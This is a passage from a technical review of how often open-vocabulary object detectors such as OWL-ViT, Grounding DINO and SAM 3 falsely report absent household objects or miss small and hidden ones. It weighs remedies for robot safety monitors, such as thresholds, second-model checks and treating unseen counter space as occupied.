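The errors aren't independent, though. A detector that mistakes a white plastic case for a phone charger will probably also mistake it for a power bank and a hearing-aid charger, so false reports tend to cluster. In an extreme case, one frame in five would have 18 false reports and the rest would have none. The average would still be 3.6 per frame, but the chance of at least one in a given frame would be 20%, instead of the 97% expected if errors were independent. Errors also repeat over time, as misses do, so a robot watching one counter would report the same few false objects repeatedly. That makes them easier to correct by hand but harder to average out.

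The pilot is only a starting point for judging a robot built today. It may overstate false detections, because OWL-ViT dates from 2022 and 0.10 is a low threshold. It may also understate them, because it drew on 30 COCO classes, which include zebras and buses, while a list of household hazards would contain more things that resemble what is on a kitchen counter.

The pilot also shows that searching with several wordings at once can increase false reports. In 176 of 2,799 pairs of an image and a class absent from it, some wordings produced a box and others didn't. A monitor that accepted a report from any wording would therefore make a false report for at least 6.3% of all pairs. The gains from combining wordings were measured on images that contained the object, so they don't account for these false reports.

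Including images that lack the target object can also change how detectors compare. With the standard class names, Grounding DINO had an AP50 of 83.3 on COCO images that contained the class, and OWL-ViT had 62.3. When *LexiDet-OVD* had both models search every image for every class, the scores fell to 59.0 and 50.1. Grounding DINO's lead shrank from 21 points to about 9, so a designer who tested only on images containing the object, such as a charger, could easily overrate Grounding DINO.

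### Searching a whole apartment

In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) tested a newer detector on scans of eight apartments, with 100 to 1,000 images per apartment. They wanted a robot to work out from its stored camera images whether an object was anywhere in a home. They ran 100 searches per apartment, 30% of them for absent objects.

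The simplest method ran SAM 3 on every image and classified the object as absent only if SAM 3 detected nothing in any of them. It correctly classified 67.6% of the absent objects, so about one in three searches for an absent object returned something else.

This is compatible with a very low error rate per image. If an apartment had 500 images and the errors were independent, the rate $p$ would satisfy $(1-p)^{500} = 0.676$, which gives about 0.08%, far below OWL-ViT's 3.6%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since one misleading object can appear in many neighbouring images but cause only one search to fail. Even at 0.08%, a monitor checking for 100 hazards, none of them present, would make a false report in about one frame in 13. At five frames per second, that is about 1,400 false reports an hour, though many would involve the same few objects.

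Paul and colleagues also tried faster methods that first pick the five most promising images. One compares CLIP embeddings, and another searches captions that a VLM wrote for the stored images. SAM 3, a language model or both then check whether the object is there. The times come from a robot with an old consumer graphics card and about 450 stored images.

| Method | Absent objects correctly rejected | Present objects found | Time per search |
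|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 on every image | 67.6% | 72.5% | 3 minutes |
| CLIP picks five, SAM 3 decides | 83.3% | 58.0% | 2 seconds |
| Captions pick five, SAM 3 decides | 92.5% | 63.8% | 2 seconds |
| Captions pick five, language model decides | 8.5% | 76.8% | 8 seconds |
| Captions pick five, language model decides with SAM 3's scores | 77.5% | 78.3% | 10 seconds |

Checking five images instead of hundreds gives SAM 3 far fewer chances to make a false report. With captions, this cut false reports by about three quarters but lowered recall by nearly 9 points. That seems a good trade for a robot fetching a cup, since a wrong answer sends it to the wrong room, but it is a poor one for a monitor, which can't protect against a hazard it misses.

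The language model did badly at rejecting absent objects when it had only captions. Paul and colleagues allowed it to infer objects that a caption didn't mention. If the captions mentioned a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner, it might infer that there was dish soap too. That is often a good guess about a kitchen, but a monitor has to report what is actually on the counter.

The results were similar on a physical robot that explored several rooms along a university hallway. Using captions with SAM 3 gave one false report in 15 searches for absent objects, while running SAM 3 on every image still rejected only about two thirds of them.

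### False reports that may be true

A test of absent objects is reliable only if its labels are correct. *OVIP-SG* (Hao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that can search a home and conclude that an object isn't there. The robot visits several viewpoints and looks in six directions from each. The software converts each detection into a 3D position and keeps only positions detected in at least three frames. A VLM then checks a close-up of each remaining candidate.

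They tested this search on simulated versions of two real homes, with 22 objects that were present according to the labels and 22 that were not. The system correctly judged 20 of the present objects and 14 of the absent ones. It therefore falsely reported 8 of the 22 absent objects, or 36%, though with so few objects the 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 57%.

Hao and colleagues examined close-ups of the eight reports scored as false, and each showed something like the target, including a vase, a clock and a knife holder. The labels for small objects were incomplete, so some of these reports were probably correct. If all eight were, the system made no false reports and found 28 of 30 objects. The researchers still counted all eight as false, but the actual rate of false reports could be anywhere from zero to 36%. Seven of the eight came from one home, so gaps in that home's labels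 are a likely explanation.

The test also shows that a correct report that an object is present can be of little use to a monitor if the reported position is wrong. The system placed only 10 of the 22 present objects within a metre of their true position, and a barrier a metre away from the charger gives no protection.

### SAM 3 on phrases that match nothing

Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on a much larger set of absent objects, with phrases chosen to be confusing. They scored whether the model correctly judged each phrase to be present in or absent from the image, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

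$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correct "present" and "absent" judgements, and $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of false reports and misses. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. SAM 3 scored 0.82 and people scored 0.94. If half the phrases were present and both kinds of error were equally common, these scores would mean error rates of 9% and 3%. The real test had a different mix, so these rates are only a rough guide.

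The 9% isn't comparable with the 0.08% from the apartments, because it comes from deliberately hard phrases and most household searches are easier. It is closer to what a robot would face when looking for a hearing-aid charger on a counter that has a phone charger on it. SAM 3 also did worse on phrases with attributes, scoring 0.76 against 0.95 for people, so searching for "white charging case" may produce more false reports than searching for "charger".

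Much of SAM 3's ability to reject absent objects comes from training on hard negatives. In shorter training runs, the model scored 0.44 without them, 0.62 with five per image and 0.68 with thirty. Its ability to locate objects that were present barely changed. A manufacturer could probably get much of the benefit for home robots by training on a modest number of pictures of soap dishes and bread bins labelled as containing no charger.

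### Why absent objects get boxes

Sometimes a model responds to whatever stands out in the image, with too little regard to the prompt. The clearest evidence comes from models that count objects named in text. *Does it Really Count?* (Pacini, Ciampi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on photos that mostly showed many objects of one kind, prompting them to count kinds that weren't there. Each false count was divided by the number of real objects, so a model that counted 40 cigarettes in a photo of 50 blueberries would score 0.8. Five of the ten models averaged above 1, which means they typically counted more absent objects than there were real ones and were in effect counting the real objects whatever the prompt.

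Detectors are probably less prone than counting models to reporting absent objects, because many counting models are based on designs that assumed the object was present. Two counting models built on Grounding DINO scored 0.35 and 0.11. But a detector could still report an absent charger in a kitchen if it does not recognize the charger's name and one shiny kettle dominates the picture.

Detectors can also report an absent object when something in the picture is similar to it in appearance or meaning. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) gives the example of a detector that mistakes muffins for dogs, and argues that such visual differences are hard to put into words. In Pacini and colleagues' test, some models built on CLIP made larger errors when the absent object's name was closer in meaning to something in the picture, while other models were barely affected.

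Context can also suggest an object that usually belongs in a scene. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured this in VLMs by digitally erasing objects from photos. They asked each model whether the erased object was there, then asked about an unrelated object that was also absent:

$$R = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{erased object}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{unrelated object})$$

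For example, the software might erase a kettle from a photo of a counter with a toaster and mugs. If a model then wrongly reported a kettle 30% of the time and a zebra 5% of the time, its $R$ would be 0.25. Models with a high $R$ also tended to report absent objects in unedited photos.

Mohammad and Younis tested 18 VLMs and found that the ranking by errors on random objects was almost unrelated to the ranking by false reports of objects that the scene suggested (a correlation of −0.15). A home robot's list is full of objects that belong in kitchens, so testing on random absent classes, as the OWL-ViT pilot largely did, could lead to choosing the wrong model as well as understating the error rate. The VLMs answered yes-or-no questions, so the results may not carry over to detectors. But SAM 3's presence score draws on the whole picture, which makes the same weakness plausible.

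### Raising the threshold

The simplest remedy is a higher score threshold, but this also makes detectors miss more objects. OWL-ViT's score for the person at the food truck was 0.199, so raising its threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 would remove that person along with some of the false reports. The older detectors that Miller and colleagues tested kept at best about a fifth of the labelled objects when the threshold was strict enough for 95% precision. In *LexiDet-OVD*'s tests at nine thresholds, YOLO-World lost recall sooner than Grounding DINO or OWLv2 as the threshold rose.

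A separate threshold for each name should work better than one for the whole list. The owner could put the charger in a drawer while the robot takes 200 pictures of the kitchen and scores each one for "hearing-aid charger". If the software set the threshold just below the second-highest score, only two pictures, or 1%, would give a false report. The robot would then score pictures of the charger itself. If these usually scored below the threshold, the designer would have to choose between false reports and misses, or find a better phrase. The test covers only what was in the kitchen that day, so a new soap dish could still be reported as a charger.

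### Letting a presence score decide

SAM 3's presence score sometimes causes the model to miss objects that are in the image. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) ran SAM 3 on COD10K, a collection of photos of camouflaged objects, with the prompt "camouflaged object". The presence score was high enough to allow detections on only 2% of the images. With the prompt "edges" on an edge-detection dataset, it was high enough on none of them. The newer SAM 3.1 behaved similarly.

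Another part of SAM 3's network, which marks matching pixels without separating them into objects, could find the right regions from these phrases, so the model had not simply failed to interpret them. The presence score then suppressed that result as well.

"Edges" is an unusual query for a detector, and the charger's name should do better. In all 18 comparisons between a plain noun and a longer phrase, the noun passed more often. But safety rules also use phrases such as "spilled water" and "broken glass", which describe a condition as much as an object. A designer should check that such phrases pass with SAM 3 on pictures of real spills before taking a lack of detections to mean that there is no spill.

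Setting the presence score to 1 recovers many of the lost detections, but the model then cannot report that nothing matches. This setting could still suit an object that the owner has said is always on the counter, such as a charger. If someone took the charger away, the robot might put a barrier around a soap dish, which is a mild error compared with leaving the charger unprotected when it is there.

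### Waiting for more frames

A monitor can ignore a detection until it appears in several frames. In video, SAM 3 delays its output by 15 frames, about half a second, and drops a new object if it matches detections in fewer than half of those frames. If false reports occurred independently in 3.6% of frames, the chance of one appearing in at least 8 of 15 would be less than one in 50 million.

Waiting for a detection to repeat over several frames removes far fewer false detections than it would if errors were independent, because these errors tend to repeat from frame to frame. It mostly removes brief errors from blur, shadows or reflections. Views from different positions are better evidence than consecutive frames, but they don't remove every lookalike. When Hao and colleagues' system searched for a coffee machine, three wrong candidates had consistent support across frames, and only the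 vision-language model (VLM) check removed them.

Waiting also delays protection, since the cup could travel most of the way to the charger in half a second. The robot could slow down gently at the first detection and wait for confirmation before changing its route. A brief false report would then delay the robot for a moment without causing a hard stop that might spill the water.

### Asking a second model

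A second model can check what the detector reports, and there is better evidence for this approach. When Carion and colleagues replaced SAM 3's presence score with the judgement of a VLM they had trained to check labels, the MCC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 and the score for locating objects rose from 65.9 to 70.8. Unlike a higher threshold, this check improved both. Adding a second VLM to remove bad masks raised the MCC to 0.87.

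Running a VLM on every name in every frame would be far too slow for a robot. The VLM could instead check only the names that the detector reports. This could remove false reports, but it would not recover objects the detector missed, and it could add misses by rejecting real objects. DAVE, one of the counting models, finds candidates and then verifies them with CLIP. It had the lowest false count on the single-object photos, at 0.08, but the lowest recall of the ten models on photos with several kinds of object, at 0.65.

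The second model may also share the detector's mistake. A VLM shown a toaster and mugs may also identify the blurry object beside them as a kettle, and Mohammad and Younis note that misled models often remain confident. Choosing the VLM carefully can help. On new images where 80% of the questions were misleading, picking a model by its ordinary error rate gave 30.4% errors, while their method, which also counts $R$, gave 18.8%. Their method brought no such gain on COCO. Showing the VLM a close-up instead of the whole counter might also reduce the influence of context, but it can't help when the soap dish looks like a charger.

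A monitor should probably keep its barrier in place while the VLM checks the reported object, and remove it only if the VLM rejects the object from more than one angle. A false report would then delay the robot by a few seconds, and the barrier would still give protection if the VLM were slow to answer.

### Showing the robot what to ignore

The same few objects cause many of the false reports in a home, so the owner could point them out. *T-Rex-Omni* notes that detectors which search by example usually take only examples of the target, so they can mistake lookalikes for it. It adds examples of what to exclude. SAM 3 also accepts such corrections, as boxes marked "not this". In Carion and colleagues' tests, three corrections, each marking a missed object or a false report, raised the main score by 21.6 points over text alone. The corrections came from the test image, so they might not carry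 over to later images.

Giving a detector an example of an object to ignore can also make it miss similar objects. If a soap dish and a charger are both small white boxes, marking the soap dish as something to ignore could lower the detector's score for the charger, so the robot should look at the charger again after every correction.

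## How often small, rare and half-hidden household objects are missed

Most remedies for false reports also cause some misses, and a robot that misses the hearing-aid charger can carry the cup over it. The charger is easy to miss because it is small, few photos show one, and it may be behind a kettle on a crowded counter. Detection benchmarks focus on rare objects, and the best detectors have become much better at finding them. Tests in homes and in scans of homes suggest that detectors still have trouble with small objects, even those with common names.

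### The long tail

A few kinds of object, such as chairs and cups, appear in a large share of photos, while thousands of others each appear in very few. Researchers call these rarer kinds the long tail, which includes most kinds of object in a home. They usually test how well a detector finds long-tail objects using the 337 rare classes in the LVIS dataset.

The meaning of a rare-class score depends on which boxes the detector trained on. *LV-OSD* (2026) uses a strict version of the test, in which detectors train on boxes for the 866 common and frequent classes but none for the rare ones. Under that rule, Detic had an average precision of 24.9 on rare classes and 32.4 overall, with help from extra photos with class labels but no boxes.

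Most recent detectors take a looser test, in which they train on other datasets and then run on LVIS without using its training labels. Liu and colleagues, who built VL-SAM-v3, list these scores:

| Detector | Rare classes | Common classes | Frequent classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, large | 22.2 | 30.7 | 38.8 |
| YOLO-World, large | 27.6 | 34.1 | 38.0 |
| LLMDet, large | 45.1 | 46.1 | 56.6 |
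| SAM 3 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 58.8 |

The older detectors do much worse on rare classes than on frequent ones, but SAM 3 does slightly better on rare classes. This may be partly because frequent classes include things like books and bottles, which often appear in large groups of small, overlapping objects.

The looser zero-shot test doesn't show that a detector was trained without boxes for the rare objects. Carion and colleagues call SAM 3's LVIS results zero-shot, but the 4 million phrases in its training data probably cover many of LVIS's rare classes. Training on LVIS labels can raise scores a lot. In the same paper, OWLv2 scores 35.2 on LVIS, and a version partly trained on LVIS scores 45.5.

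An object that is rare in LVIS may be fairly common in SAM 3's training data. That should help with most household objects, but less with the charger, which isn't in LVIS. The rare-class score covers only objects on LVIS's list of 1,203, so it may be too optimistic for objects that aren't on the list.

False reports and loosely drawn boxes lower average precision, as missed objects do, so a score of 61.9 doesn't mean that SAM 3 misses 38% of rare objects.

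### Fetching things in real homes

Tests of robots that fetch things give more direct evidence. *OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) tested a wheeled, one-armed robot in 10 homes, with 171 trials of picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. A person first scanned each room with a phone. OWL-ViT then searched every frame of the scan for a long list of names based on ScanNet200, and the software stored a CLIP embedding for each detected object in a 3D map with 5 cm cells. To find an object, the robot went to the cell that best matched the request.

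The robot completed 58.5% of its tasks in rooms left as they were. The success rate rose to 82.4% after the researchers tidied up, improved the queries, and excluded objects that were too large, slippery or see-through.

Errors in finding and reaching the object ended 15% of trials in the untidied rooms and 4% after the final clean-up. They made up a little over a third of all failures at first and about a quarter at the end. Most other failures came from grasping. Across all trials, the most common single cause of failure was retrieving the wrong object from the map, at 9.3%.

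If nothing on the original list matched the charger well enough for OWL-ViT to produce a box during the scan, the charger would never enter the map. Because this robot always goes to the best match, a later request for "hearing-aid charger" would send it to a different object. A safety monitor that used the same map would put its barrier there too.

Liu and colleagues compare their result with the 2023 HomeRobot challenge, where the supplied software used Detic to find objects and the winning team completed 33% of the tasks. The gap is weak evidence of how the two detectors compare, because OK-Robot had a scan of each room in advance and the tasks differed in other ways.

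### Cups and bottles in 2026

Newer systems rely less on a single scan. PreNav, which Feng, Xie and colleagues present in *Decide Before You Move* (2026), maps only walls and large furniture, because small objects move between visits. It plans a route past the furniture where the target is likely to be and runs a detector along the way.

The tests of PreNav used simulated versions of five real buildings, with 100 searches for each of ten kinds of object. They compared SAM 3 with Mask R-CNN, a conventional detector limited to COCO's 80 classes, and with labels taken directly from the simulator. The table shows the percentage of successful searches for seven of the ten kinds of object.

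| Target | Mask R-CNN | SAM 3 | Simulator's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven | 79 | 91 | 96 |
| Chair | 70 | 73 | 98 |
| Refrigerator | 41 | 71 | 75 |
| Vase | 33 | 34 | 66 |
| Book | 29 | 18 | 53 |
| Bottle | 20 | 16 | 67 |
| Cup | 2 | 1 | 40 |

With SAM 3, the robot found refrigerators nearly as often as with the simulator's labels, but it found only one cup in 100 searches. Cups are among the most common objects in training sets, so rarity can't explain the low rate for cups.

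The 1% isn't a miss rate, because searches could fail for reasons other than a missed object. Feng and colleagues found that the simulator's labels and the map used for scoring disagreed about some small objects. In one building, the labels included two bottles that the scoring map lacked, so a robot that found either bottle would have failed. Some failed searches may also have ended at the wrong object. The camera images came from 3D scans, which can blur small things. Even so, the gap between 1% and 40% for cups is large enough to suggest a real weakness with small objects.

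On a real robot in a cluttered laboratory, PreNav with SAM 3 succeeded in 13 of 15 trials. In one of the two failures, the target was a four-legged robot standing on open floor, away from any furniture. The search route never brought it into view, so no detector could have found it.

Carion and colleagues also tested SAM 3 on images similar to what a home robot would see. Their main score multiplies how well the model locates objects by how well it judges whether they are present. SAM 3 scored 45.6 on images from DROID, a collection of robot-arm recordings, and 38.6 on images from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of daily life. OWLv2 scored 7.3 and 5.5. SAM 3 averaged 49.6 over ten kinds of image, so robot scenes were only slightly harder than average for it, and first-person views were clearly harder.

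### Pots and faucets in plain view

Detectors sometimes miss ordinary objects that a person would see at once. For *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) collected photos in which VLMs report objects that aren't there. To make sure the object was absent, they ran OWLv2 on each photo and discarded the photo if any box for the object scored above 0.1. They then checked ten of the remaining photos for each of 380 kinds of object. The object was present in 5.2% of the photos they checked, and another 7.8% were unclear.

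The 5.2% isn't OWLv2's miss rate either, because a miss rate must also count the photos in which OWLv2 found the object, and the researchers had already discarded those. They had also kept only photos in which a VLM reported the object, which makes it more likely that the object was really there.

Most of the errors came from a few kinds of object. Some errors are easy to explain: the mountain bikes were tiny, the query "car" didn't cover vans, and the mice were plush toys. But OWLv2 also missed pots and faucets in clear view, where its best box scored below 0.1. Many monitors would use a higher threshold and miss more. An average over 380 kinds of object would hide a problem like this, so a designer should check recall separately for each object that the rules depend on.

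Human labellers also miss objects. Augustin and colleagues rechecked 137 COCO images in which a VLM had reported an object labelled as absent, and found the object in 35 of them. Recall scores cover only the objects that labellers noticed, so if labellers and detectors tend to overlook the same small things, published recall is too high for the objects that matter here.

### Why a charger goes undetected

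Distance is probably the most common cause. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ covers about

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ depends on the camera. PreNav's simulated camera is 640 pixels wide with a 79° field of view, which gives $f = 320/\tan(39.5°)$, or about 388. A charger 8 cm across is then 62 pixels wide at half a metre, 31 at one metre and 10 at three metres. *FocusOVD* (2026) follows the usual convention that an object is small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, so this camera makes the charger a small object from about a metre away.

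Published home tests mostly use larger objects. In the 12 household scenes of Pätzold and colleagues, the average object filled 5% of the picture, yet the retrained Grounding DINO still found only 53% of the objects when given a short list of object names. A charger one metre from PreNav's camera would fill about 0.3% of the picture.

Occlusion removes pixels too, and it may remove the ones needed to identify the object. If the kettle hides the slots where the hearing aids go, the visible part of the charger is just a white plastic corner. None of these home tests varied occlusion alone. The closest, OK-Robot's clean-up, changed the clutter, the queries and the choice of objects together. Detectors also normally outline only the visible part of an object, so even if the charger is detected, the monitor would leave its hidden half unprotected.

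Transparent objects cause a different problem. A detector may find a glass jug in the image while the depth camera measures the distance to the wall behind it. OK-Robot's depth readings of transparent objects were incomplete, which caused grasp failures. For a monitor, a jug with the wrong 3D position is nearly as bad as a missed jug, even though it would count as found when measuring the detector's recall.

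An unusual viewpoint can also make a familiar object hard to recognise. People usually photograph things from above or at an angle. PreNav's camera is 88 cm above the floor, and a kitchen counter is typically about 90 cm high, so the camera would capture the front edge of the counter and little of what is on it. This may partly explain why cups were detected so poorly.

The last cause of missed objects is an unfamiliar name. OK-Robot failed to find an ointment called "green zandu balm" but found it as "green zandu balm container", probably because the extra word identifies the type of object. This is the easiest cause to fix, since the robot can test several phrases when the owner adds the rule.

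### Blind spots in the picture

In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) found that where an object is in the picture can matter more than what it is. They took 179 street photos, each with one stray object on the road, and used an image generator to replace that object with many others, made from random combinations of dictionary words. They searched for the objects with vague prompts such as "object" and "object on the street".

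At a threshold of 0.1, Grounding DINO missed 14% of the real objects with the prompt "object" and 44% with "something on the street". The 14% miss rate came with about ten false boxes per photo.

One study made four sets of generated images with slightly different settings and counted the detector's misses in each street scene. The counts correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 between sets, although the objects were different each time. They correlated less with misses of the real objects, at 0.44 to 0.61. When the detector missed one object in a scene, it therefore usually missed others in the same place.

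The researchers then placed objects at 2,000 random positions on the road in each of several scenes. Grounding DINO missed objects in some areas of a picture and found nearly all of them in others. The pattern remained when they inserted only robots, so it didn't come from differences between objects. The blind areas changed with the scene, the prompt and the detector.

The finding about blind spots should carry over to a kitchen, where a fixed camera above a counter records the charger at the same place in nearly every frame. If that place is a blind spot, more frames won't help. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over, because roads look nothing like counters and generated objects can look unnatural. The prompts were vague, so a specific name such as "laptop" might not have the same blind spots. The objects were also fairly large for a detector, covering at least 3,000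 pixels, or about three times the area of a charger one metre from PreNav's camera.

Because the blind areas differ between detectors and prompts, a second detector or a second phrase might find what the first one misses. Mütze and colleagues didn't test combinations, and a monitor that accepted a detection from either would also accept the false detections of both.

### Ten frames of the same kettle

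If a detector found chargers in 70% of frames and its misses were independent, it would miss the same charger in ten consecutive frames only about six times in a million ($0.3^{10}$). But if the charger is behind a kettle and neither the camera nor the kettle moves, the detector misses it in all ten frames.

Real kitchens contain a mixture of both cases. Let $h$ be the share of chargers that the detector can't find from where the robot stands, and let $r$ be its recall per frame for the others. Then

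$$P(\text{missed in all } n \text{ frames}) = h + (1-h)(1-r)^n$$

All three rows below have the same recall of 70% per frame:

| Chargers it can never find ($h$) | Recall for the rest ($r$) | Missed in all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.0006% |
| 10% | 78% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

The third detector leaves tens of thousands of times as many chargers unprotected as the first, but a benchmark of single images can't show the difference between these rows.

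Paul and colleagues' apartment searches suggest that $h$ can be large. SAM 3 missed 27.5% of the objects present even when it checked every stored image. Some of those objects may have been visible in only a few images, but if misses were independent, SAM 3 would almost never miss an object that was visible in dozens.

Moving the camera can bring a hidden object into view if the camera moves far enough. Suppose the kettle is 15 cm wide and one metre from the camera, and the charger is 20 cm behind it. The camera has to move about 25 cm sideways before the edge of the charger comes into view and about 65 cm before all of it does. If the robot takes ten frames while shifting only a few centimetres, the charger stays hidden in all of them.

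### Getting more pixels

Moving closer is the most dependable way to find a small object, since halving the distance doubles the object's width in pixels. The robot should do this before it picks up the cup. A wrist camera could pass half a metre above the counter, and from that height the charger would be about 62 pixels wide, even at PreNav's modest resolution.

A sharper camera helps only if the detector uses the extra pixels. The version of OWL-ViT described earlier accepts images of 768 by 768 pixels, so the software has to shrink a larger photo, including the charger in it. The robot can instead cut the photo into tiles and run the detector on each one. Using four tiles doubles the charger's width in pixels but requires four runs, which on the Jetson computer would take about 40 milliseconds for the smallest OWL-ViT and 0.8 seconds for the largest. The tiles should overlap, or a border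 could cut the charger in two. A tile also shows less of the surroundings, which may make a plain white case harder to identify.

More pixels do nothing for a charger that is completely hidden, and they probably wouldn't have helped with the pots and faucets.

### Remembering what was there

A robot that saw the charger this morning can keep protecting it after someone puts a kettle in front of it, but only if its memory is designed for safety. Carion and colleagues' SAM 3 tracker drops objects that no longer match new detections, so it could remove the charger from the monitor's list soon after the kettle hides it. A safer rule would delete a remembered object only when the robot has a clear view of the spot and finds it empty.

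Mapping software can also lose small objects by merging them into the furniture they stand on, though Hao and colleagues raised recall for the affected classes from 15.8 to 43.2 with a better merging rule. Stored maps also go out of date. If the owner moves the charger while the robot is in another room, the barrier on the map stays where the charger used to be, so the robot still has to look again before it carries water across the counter.

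### Examples from the home

Pictures of the owner's charger should help most when the object is rare or its name is unfamiliar. SAM 3's one-box test used an example from the current image, and an old photo will probably help less. The detector in *DETR-ViP* (2026), which takes examples instead of text, scored consistently higher with examples from the test image than with general examples of the class.

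A short round of extra training may be more useful. With ten labelled examples per class, Carion and colleagues raised SAM 3's average precision from 61.0 to 71.8 on 13 varied image sets, and from 15.2 to 36.5 on a group of specialised ones. The examples didn't come from the test images, so this is closer to what a robot could do with ten photos of the charger from different sides.

VL-SAM-v3 adds examples without retraining the detector for each new object. It stores a large number of labelled image regions, each with a vector $v_i$ for its appearance. For each query, it retrieves the 12 entries that best match the name and the scene, and averages their vectors with the weights

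$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i/0.07}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/0.07}}$$

where $s_i$ is how well entry $i$ matches. If there were only two entries, with matches of 0.80 and 0.66, the first would get 88% of the weight. The software then looks for parts of the current image that resemble the average and passes their locations to the detector as hints. This raised LLMDet's score on rare LVIS classes from 45.1 to 50.9 and left its score on frequent classes at 56.6. SAM 3 gained only 1.5 points on rare classes, perhaps because it already had so many examples in training.

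Liu and colleagues filled this memory from a public dataset. A home robot could add the owner's belongings to it, which would probably help more with an unusual device. AnomNOVIC's results on its own tabletop also suggest that pictures from the robot's workspace are worth collecting. Neither the memory nor the pictures help when the charger is behind the kettle.

### Treating hidden space as occupied

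A robot usually can't tell when its detector has missed an object in plain view. It can tell, at least in part, where occlusion might be hiding one, because its depth readings show which areas it hasn't seen. OK-Robot already uses this information when it drives, treating unexplored parts of its floor map as blocked.

A monitor could apply the same rule to a counter and keep open cups away from the space above any area that the robot hasn't seen. The cost depends on the camera's height. If a kettle of height $k$ stands at horizontal distance $d$ from a camera that is $H$ above the counter, it hides the counter for a distance of

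$$\frac{dk}{H-k}$$

behind it. With a kettle 25 cm tall, a camera one metre away and 50 cm above the counter can't see the next metre, which is more than the depth of most counters. A camera half a metre away and one metre above the counter loses only about 17 cm. So the rule would be impractical for a robot with a low camera, but quite cheap for one that first looks down from above.

Testing the robot with the objects its rules depend on is the only real safeguard against misses in plain view. The number of positions tested matters more than the number of frames. If the robot finds the charger in all 30 different places tested on the counter, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate for places like those is below 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 places, too many for an owner to test but reasonable for a manufacturer.
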